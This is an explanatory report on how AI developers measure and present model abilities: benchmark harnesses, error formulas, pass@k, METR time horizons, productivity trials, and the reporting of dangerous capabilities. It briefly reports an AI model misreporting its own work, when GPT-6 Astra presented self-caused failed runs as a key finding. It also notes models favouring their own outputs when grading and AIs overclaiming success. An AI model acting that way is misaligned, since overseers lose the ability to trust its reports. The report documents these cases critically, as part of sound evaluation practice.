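OpenAI's newest model leads in one column and Anthropic's in the other. The models' scores span 31 points with the standard harness, but with adapters the benchmark is saturated and hardly separates them. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, even though the foundation promises in its policy to label every result. The 97.7% presumably comes from a run with an adapter, since Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

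Small models can also score well if developers put enough work into the system around them. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, describes an entry to ARC Prize's competition that ran an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents kept files of reusable scripts, confirmed rules and discarded guesses, and it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, but the difference doesn't show that Qwen is the better model, because the games were different and Frieder had compressed Qwen, trained it further and tuned the whole system for the contest.

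### The changing setup of SWE-bench Verified

ARC-AGI-3 is unusual because one organization ran both setups and published both scores. On SWE-bench Verified, each developer tested its own models with its own setup, and the details of that setup changed from one release to the next.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6% on 477 of the 500 tasks, leaving out 23 that wouldn't run on its systems. It said the score would fall to 52.1% if those 23 counted as failures. For its earlier model o3-mini, it averaged four tries per task with one harness and allowed five with another.

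For a similar reason, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks in February 2025. The model scored 63.7% with a simple harness and 70.3% with one that generated several patches, discarded those that broke existing tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. From Claude 4 onward, Anthropic used all 500 tasks but averaged results over different numbers of runs: 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

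In June 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.6% with a single attempt and 67.2% when it made multiple attempts, judged its own patches and picked one.

These choices can easily change which model appears to be ahead. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and its successor Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, but Anthropic noted that a change to the prompt raised the newer model's score to 81.4%. The choices also make progress over time harder to measure. In its February 2026 audit of the benchmark, OpenAI wrote that the top score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The 74.9% was OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 on 477 tasks, while the 80.9% was Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.5 on 500. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23 tasks, so the real rise was between about 5 and 9 points.

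### The margin of error

Even if two developers use identical setups, some of the difference between their scores will be luck. The usual measure of this is the *standard error*, which estimates how far a score would typically move if the testers drew a new set of similar items. For a test that marks each item as pass or fail,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of items passed and n is the number of items. For a model that passes 80% of 500 tasks, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The customary 95% range is roughly two standard errors either way, so the developer could write "80%, with a 95% range of 76.5% to 83.5%". Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. With 100 tasks it would be 4 points.

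The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 100%. If a model passes all 100 items on a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model whose true failure rate is 3% would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Developers should report such scores with a method designed for extremes, such as the Wilson interval.

To compare two models, a reader might combine their standard errors. Two models near 80% would give √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points for the gap between them. But this ignores that both models took the same test. They will usually both pass the easy tasks and both fail the hardest ones, so only the tasks on which they differ say anything about which is better. A *paired comparison* counts those. If the first model alone passes b tasks and the second alone passes c,

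gap = (b − c) / n

standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose two models differ on 40 of the 500 tasks. The first wins 25 of them and the second wins 15, so the first is 2 points ahead. The standard error of that gap is √(40 − 0.2) / 500, or about 1.3 points, which is half of what the cruder method gave. The 95% range for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, so it includes zero. If the models were equally good, each of the 40 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would happen about 15% of the time, so the developer shouldn't claim a lead. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 13 would happen only about 4% of the time, so the claim would be reasonable with that result.

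Outsiders need each model's result on every task to make a paired comparison, because two percentages in a launch table don't show how many tasks only one of the models passed. A developer could publish the list of passes and failures with almost no extra work.

### Repeated runs and related items

Running the test several times reduces one kind of luck but not another. Averaging over runs smooths out a model's inconsistency on a single item. The choice of items is also partly luck, and no number of reruns changes that. With K runs of every item,

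standard error = √((B + W / K) / n)

where B is how much the model's chance of passing varies between items, and W is the average run-to-run luck on a single item. For pass-or-fail items, B and W add up to p(1 − p).

Reruns reduce the standard error more for some models than for others. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of the 500 tasks, all the uncertainty comes from variation between runs, and 25 runs would cut the standard error from 1.8 points to about 0.4. If it always passes the same 400 tasks and always fails the other 100, all 25 runs would give 80%, and the standard error would still be 1.8 points because the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Real models lie between these extremes. A developer that reports an average of 25 runs with a tiny margin of error may have counted only the variation between runs.

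That can be legitimate if the claim concerns only those 500 tasks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has a larger margin of error. In a voluntary draft guide issued in January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, NIST also asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty and share details of how they ran the test.

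The formulas so far assume that items are independent, which is often false. In SWE-bench Verified, 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django. A model that knows Django well will tend to pass many of those together, so they contain less information than 231 unrelated tasks would. If items come in equal groups of m, and r is how strongly results within a group go together (from 0 to 1), the standard error grows by a factor of

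√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

With groups of 10 and r = 0.2, the 1.8 points become 3.0. Evan Miller of Anthropic found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that allowing for groups could more than triple the standard error on some popular tests.

ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem, since each game has several levels. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so its results on levels of the same game will be correlated. The effective number of independent items in the public set is therefore closer to 25, the number of games, than to the total number of levels. A score of 38.3% on 25 games could have a standard error as high as 10 points. OpenAI's 25-point gain from the two settings is probably too large to be luck, but a 5-point gain on those games would be very weak evidence of a real improvement.

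### Scores with several attempts

Developers sometimes report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI gave the standard way to estimate it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The tester runs each item n times, where n here is the number of attempts and not the number of items, and counts the c attempts that pass. Then

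pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all fail. The tester averages the result over all items. If a model passes an item on 3 of 10 attempts, its pass@1 on that item is 30%, but its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A headline of 92% for a model that usually fails would mislead most readers.

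The Astra announcement reports both numbers for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Together, the two figures show what kind of failures a model has. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. It reached only 68.7%, so there must be many tasks it almost always fails.

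Pass@k is a fair measure when the user can easily tell a success from a failure. A hacker can try four attacks and see which one works, so a safety team should care about pass@4 or higher. But a programmer who gets four plausible patches has no hidden tests to identify the right one. The multiple-attempt scores that Anthropic and Google reported on SWE-bench Verified are more realistic in this respect, because their harnesses had to choose a patch without seeing the hidden tests. Running several attempts still costs several times as much as running one.

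A buyer who wants a model to work unattended may need to know the chance that every attempt succeeds. A model with an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four independent jobs will complete all four only 41% of the time.

### Composite indexes

A composite index combines the scores from several benchmarks into one number, usually a weighted average. This reduces the effect of luck on any one test and gives readers a quick ranking, but the index's makers have to choose the tests and weights. Revising an index can change a model's rank even if the model stays the same. The rank of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, changed when Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026.

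Suppose an index averages three tests. Model A scores 90, 60 and 60, for an average of 70. Model B scores 70, 70 and 65, for an average of about 68. The index maker then replaces the first test, which has become too easy, with a harder one on which A scores 50 and B scores 55. A's average falls to about 57 and B's to about 63, so B is now ahead. Replacing the test may have been sensible, but a journalist who wrote that B had "overtaken" A would be wrong, because neither model changed.

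An index can also stay the same while a model changes a lot. In early September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both had about 61 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. According to The Next Web, Astra gave wrong answers much less often on a test of knowledge and did better on long office tasks, but it did worse on customer support for a bank, scientific programming, reasoning over long texts and another set of economically useful tasks. A bank and a research library could reasonably choose different models, for reasons the index doesn't show.

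OpenAI's launch table specifies version 4.1.1 of the index. This was useful because Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, with harder tasks and more private tests, a day later. Anyone who quotes an index should give the version. The publisher can help by recalculating older models' scores whenever it changes the tests, and by listing the weights and the score on each test so that readers can apply their own weights.

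### Settings to disclose

Most of the settings below fit in a footnote or a linked file. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI did this well for one test, FrontierCode. The company printed the extra instructions it had given the model and said it hadn't optimized them for the test.

| Setting | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and date, and whether customers get the same one |
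| Test | Its version, the number of items, any items left out and why, and whether the set is public |
| Harness | Its name and version, a link to the code, and whether its builders had seen the test items |
| Prompts | The full text, including any instructions added for this test |
| Memory | What the model keeps between steps, how much it can hold and what happens when that is full |
| Reasoning effort | The level behind the headline score, and the scores at every other level tested |
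| Tools | Whether the model could run code or search the web, and which sites the testers blocked |
| Attempts | How many per item, and who or what chose the final answer |
| Runs | How many, and whether the score is the average or the best |
| Budget | The limits on time, tokens and money, and what the run cost |
| Grading | Automatic tests, human graders or a model, and which model |
| Margin of error | The standard error, the kinds of luck it covers, how it treats related items, and a paired comparison for any claimed lead |
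| Rivals' scores | Who ran each one, and every setting that differed |
| Index | The version, the tests in it and their weights |
| Revisions | The date and reason for each change to a published figure |

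## Showing what a model can do in real work

A developer could disclose all these settings and still leave buyers unsure whether the model can do the work they need. Several other methods come closer to answering that question. Experts can grade the model's work, people can use the model in a trial, and the developer can study what happens after release or point to one impressive result. Most of these methods take longer than a benchmark run, and all of them leave the developer some room to pick results that flatter its model.

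### Grading real jobs

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents tasks from his own job, and the agents failed all of them. Epoch AI explained that the idea was to pick tasks people do regularly and keep checking how well AI does them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger version that the group now runs, which covers five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The model has to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch checks the result against a rubric listing what it would expect from its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task to the model.

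In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks. That fit their benchmark results, since Lee had put them only two points apart on Epoch's index. In November, Hong tested their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. A buyer with similar work who looked only at the index would have missed that 17-point difference.

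A model that scores 65% may be passing the easier items on the rubric, as Hong and colleagues point out, so the score doesn't show that it is two-thirds of the way to automation. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Somebody at Epoch would have had to notice the mistake and redo the work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the outputs if a person had submitted them.

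Having a model do the grading would be cheaper, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

Epoch's results depend on its choice of tasks and on its standard, which is that of one small research organization. A lower standard can change the verdict. For example, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This makes sense if the aim is to see what models still can't do, but it is part of the reason no model met the standard on any task. A developer that quotes such a study should say which tasks the testers dropped.

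OpenAI's GDPval covers far more kinds of work. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks from their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A model and a human professional each complete the task, and another expert from the same occupation compares the two results without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first with 47.6%. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

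GPT-5.5 did very badly on another test with human graders, the Remote Labor Index, so the previous result doesn't show that it could replace most professionals. The index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators compare the model's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate, 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best model when the index was first released. Some of that increase may be due to the Center's improvements to the harness.

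Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap between 84.9% and 6.3%. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and it usually ends in a document or a spreadsheet. A freelance project may require a 3D model or a finished video. Epoch AI's Florian Brand and Greg Burnham reviewed tests of "economic value" in February 2026. Longterm Wiki reproduces their conclusion that progress on these tests will correlate with usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

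Researchers also disagree about which jobs to include. OpenAI chose fields by their contribution to the economy. Kan and colleagues call this a mistake, because AI's impact is very uneven and the best models are already not worth paying for on many tasks. Their GDPx leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and trading. The two approaches measure different things, and either is reasonable if the developer says which it used. But the choice can change which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, despite doing poorly on software engineering. In the same month, it finished 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks.

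Graded work can also cover a whole project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a technique for training AI models that would match one in a recent human paper the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. One paper is a tiny sample, and this one may have been unusually good, but the agents couldn't have memorized the answer, so the comparison is hard to game. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", which is a good reason not to accept a model's own account of its success.

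### How long a task can a model do?

METR, the research group that rates tasks by how long they take people, uses those times to estimate a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group gets this number:

1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
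2. It runs the model several times on each task and checks for cheating.
3. It fits a curve to the results and reads off the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

The curve, which METR (2026) sets out in an analysis from March, is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one-half. The 80% horizon is

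h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to this, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A company that needs reliable work should look at the 80% horizon. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that estimate is not reliable. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

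A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model has about an even chance of success across tasks at its horizon, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people whose times were used to measure task length were new to the material, so they resemble freelancers or new hires more than employees who know a project well.

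METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's previous set of tasks could not have measured this, because METR considered its results unreliable above 16 hours.

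The error ranges on time horizons are wide. In March, METR described them as often a factor of two in both directions, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours. Estimates of the growth rate also vary. In January, METR (2026) compared two versions of its task set and found that horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old tasks (range 129 to 211) and every 131 days on the new ones.

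METR itself has published much of the criticism. In its March analysis, METR recalculated results under different assumptions, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because that model was closest to the limit of the tasks. The last three rows below apply METR's general estimates for leading models to the 12-hour figure.

| Assumption | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
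| Leave out the tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Pretend that the model passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Use another reasonable curve | As low as about 8 hours |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |

In the third row, oddly, improving the model's results lowers its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the standard curve fall gradually, which raises its estimate for long tasks. The second row shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR had about 230 tasks, and Opus 4.6's advantage on the public ones came almost entirely from a group of five. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those five, and METR thinks the high scores were legitimate.

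The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times in any such collection probably include some overestimates. These could be a bigger problem in the November results, which include much longer tasks than before, if METR had to estimate many of the lengths.

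Another criticism concerns the scale of time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens claims about steady exponential progress more than it weakens comparisons between two current models. Fithian recommends publishing horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty.

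The most important limit for buyers is that most of METR's original tasks had clear instructions and answers a computer could check. The November update added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer can fairly say that its model completes week-long software tasks half the time, but not that it can do a person's job for a week.

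### Does the model help people?

A model can pass a test and still waste its user's time. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes and a model gets it right 70% of the time. If writing the request and checking the answer take 20 minutes, and the programmer does the task by hand whenever the model fails, the average is

20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes

If checking takes 45 minutes instead, the average is 63 minutes and the programmer would be better off without the model, even though its score is still 70%.

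Developers sometimes claim gains in real work without measuring them. In the GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI says the model brings "significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks". Its evidence is a simulation on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, where Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75. This shows that Astra is faster and better on the test. Showing that people get more work done with it would require timing them as they work.

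In 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. The models in that trial are now very old, so the slowdown is no guide to current ones. But the programmers misjudged the effect by almost 40 percentage points, which is still a reason for caution when an AI developer quotes satisfied users.

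METR then repeated the trial with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for programmers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, though both error ranges included no effect. METR didn't trust these estimates, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI's help with, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains.

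A newer design avoids asking anyone to give up AI. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A buyer needs this comparison when deciding whether to upgrade, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. The study was also a pilot with a single task, and progress is easy to measure when the work is optimizing a program's speed.

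Even a reliable speed-up on one task doesn't translate directly into more output. METR (2026) uses a formula from economics for researchers who divide their time between coding and other work:

overall speed-up = (s × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − s)^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here s is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and now code three times as fast. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), they get 1.5 times as much done. If code can replace other work fairly easily (σ = 2), they get twice as much done. METR doesn't know which value of σ is right for AI research, so it tries a range. A developer that has measured only how much faster coding has become should limit its claim to that.

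### Doctors and simulated cases

Some jobs are too risky for a trial with an untested model, so researchers simulate them. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

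This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because the system has to decide what to find out. The physicians could also use reference materials on the hard cases, which is fairer than testing them from memory. But they were generalists, and in practice many of them would refer a very hard case to a specialist. The gap was 47 points on the hard cases and 33 on the typical ones, mostly because the physicians did better on the typical ones. Reporting only the hard-case scores in a headline would exaggerate the system's advantage in ordinary practice.

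The study supports the claim that the system diagnoses simulated cases better than generalists working without it. A hospital would also want to know how well doctors do when they use the system, and whether patients recover sooner. We can't infer from the system's accuracy alone how often doctors would ignore a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one.

### What usage records show

After release, a developer can see what people do with its model. Anthropic publishes data that match Claude usage to occupations and their tasks. The data also separate ways of using Claude, such as giving it a whole task, checking one's own work or learning something. For a period starting in May 2026, document management specialists ranked first among occupations, with 5.1% of usage. People in this job may not be Claude's heaviest users, because one of the job's listed tasks is searching databases for information,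 which people in many other jobs also do.

These records are good evidence of demand, but they don't measure the quality of the work. Someone may use a model every day for drafts and throw half of them away. Users also avoid tasks the model has failed at before, so a high success rate in the records may partly reflect their caution.

The opposite mistake is to treat low use as proof of low ability. Ftrain quotes Anthropic's comparison of records from Claude Code, its programming tool, with a METR time horizon of nearly five hours. Only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic explains that the numbers are not directly comparable because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Nobody interrupts the model in METR's tests, while in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users step in.

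Developers also ask users or their own staff how much faster they work with a model. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a median twofold speed-up among its heaviest users and a mean of more than threefold. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that these numbers were inflated. METR's 2025 trial gives good reason for that suspicion.

Asking about speed and value separately can help a little, as METR (2026) did in a survey from May 2026. A programmer might use AI to build a chart ten times as fast as by hand, but if nobody needed the chart, the gain in value is close to zero. The survey answers are still people's own estimates, though.

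Internal productivity records, such as the amount of code a team completes, don't rely on people's memory, but they have other problems. Output may have changed because the team hired people or switched projects, and AI tends to write longer code. Outsiders also rarely see the data. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but the published version was heavily redacted. METR's involvement is better than Anthropic's word alone, but readers still can't check how METR reached that number.

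### One impressive result

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that this was a misrepresentation. The site marked problems as "open" if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post. Finding those papers was useful, and it would have been accurate to report that GPT-5 had found the solutions by searching the literature.

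On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers. These programs check every step, so readers don't have to trust the model or the company. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

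A proof checker wouldn't have prevented the mistake of October 2025, because a proof copied from an old paper can be correct. Showing that a result is new requires a separate literature search by people who know the field.

A proof also can't show how often the model succeeds. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind and tries 300 of them, the chance of at least one success is

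1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If a model solves only a few of the many hard problems it attempts, its developer has a real achievement to announce, but a buyer who gives it one such problem will almost certainly be disappointed. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, gives information that is usually missing. It reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 unsolved Erdős problems at first, and 5 after repeated attempts that cost more than $220,000. That is a success rate of about 7% and a cost of at least $44,000 per solution. Solving even one of these problems is remarkable, and reporting how many the model attempted lets a mathematician know what to expect without diminishing the achievement.

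People may also have contributed. Google DeepMind's December proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a prediction in number theory, came from a team of AI agents that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided, according to Radar Digital. Guidance can mean anything from choosing the problem to supplying the main idea, and these support very different claims about what the model can do alone. A developer announcing an achievement should therefore disclose:

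- how many problems it tried, how it chose them, and what happened with the others
- how many attempts the model made, and what they cost
- every hint, correction and choice between drafts that came from a person
- who checked the result, and who checked that it was new
- whether customers can use the same model

Explaining how a small demonstration was made can take only a sentence or two. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) shows a video that Fable 5.2 made, prints the full request and says that the video was the first attempt, with no further feedback. Readers can send the same request. They still don't know how typical the result is, because Mollick had used the model "quite a bit" and could choose what to write about, but they know much more than they would from a polished clip in a launch announcement.

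### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost and speed | Comparing models | Room for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded real work | Hours of expert time per task; days or weeks | Good if the same experts grade every model on the same tasks | Choice of jobs, graders and standard |
| Time horizon | Expensive to build, because people must do long tasks; then one to two weeks per model | Good within one version of the task set | Small if an outsider runs it, though tasks and curves matter |
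| Trial with people | Pay for every participant; weeks or months | Poor across trials with different people or tasks | Choice of participants, task and comparison group |
| Simulated cases | Expensive to build and to run with professionals; cheap to repeat with a new model | Good on shared cases | Choice of cases and of human opponents |
| Field data | Cheap for the developer; available only after some use | Poor, since each model has different users | Large, because outsiders rarely see the records |
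| Single achievement | From a few dollars to a large project; impossible to schedule | Poor, unless several models try the same problems | Very large if the developer hides failures |

A developer with a few weeks before a launch could supplement its benchmark scores with expert-graded work, using tasks similar to those it expects customers to assign. To limit cherry-picking, it would choose the tasks and the passing standard before seeing any output. The experts would grade each piece without knowing which model or person produced it. A trial with users will rarely finish before launch, but the developer can announce the trial's design on launch day, including what it will measure and when it will report the results, so that a disappointing result would be hard to hide.

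## Reporting that a model cannot do something dangerous

A developer wants the highest score it can get when it is selling a model, but it may want a low score when the test informs a safety decision. If tests suggest that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the developer can release it sooner and with fewer safeguards. Testers can get a low score without falsifying anything if they use a basic harness, allow one attempt and stop when the model fails.

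OpenAI naturally announced the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, but a developer trying to show that its model lacked an ability would prefer the lower one. The main worry when a developer reports that a model can't do something is therefore *under-elicitation*, which means putting too little effort into getting the model's best performance. Developers sometimes also have a reason to play up a model's dangerous abilities, because warning people that a model is powerful also promotes it.

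### The argument behind "cannot"

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should list and defend each assumption behind a claim of safety. For example, a developer might test its model on smaller tasks, such as finding a flaw in one program, and conclude from the model's failure that it can't break into a company's network.

A model's failure at a test task matters only if an attacker would have to complete that task. For example, if there is another way into a network, the model might succeed at the real attack even though it fails the test. The developer therefore has to know the possible routes to harm about as well as attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be achievable for misuse by people, though it would be hard when the attackers have a government's resources.

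The testers also have to try at least as hard as an attacker would. Attackers may find ways around a model's refusals, so the testers need a version without safety training. They also need good tools and permission to train the model further on the task.

As with any other claim, the developer should set the threshold before it sees the result. Otherwise, it could raise the threshold to keep the model below it.

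Finally, the claim has to remain true when the model is used with better tools. A better harness can greatly improve a model's results, as Schema did on ARC-AGI-3, and attackers can make similar improvements after a release. Assurances about what AI can do become outdated even faster as new models appear. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend. A developer should therefore leave a margin between the result and the threshold, and state when it will test again.

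Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop the development of high-risk systems if the developer can't justify its assumptions. They also believe several of these assumptions can't be justified today, especially for AI systems that act on their own and might find ways to cause harm that no person would think of. If regulators applied this rule strictly, it could halt most work on advanced models. But a developer can publish the list of assumptions even if no regulator adopts the rule, and readers could then see which ones it has no evidence for.

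### The model reports of 2025

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published safety test results in spring 2025, but the results mostly did not support the companies' conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its model o3 scored close to the maximum on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores put o3 below the threshold, or what scores would have crossed it. OpenAI also said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say how many would be sufficient.

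Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons but did not explain how it had decided this. For one group of three hacking tests, it reported only that Claude Opus 4 "achieved generally higher performance" than an older model, which had already passed two of them.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with people's scores. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added scores for human experts from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, a reader who sees the human scores will be much less reassured than one who sees only that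 Gemini has improved. Human scores are the first thing to look for in any newer Google report.

The companies also gave outsiders little reason to trust their elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't explain why. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

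### A checklist for dangerous-capability tests

STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to, and the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out
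- how the test was built and graded
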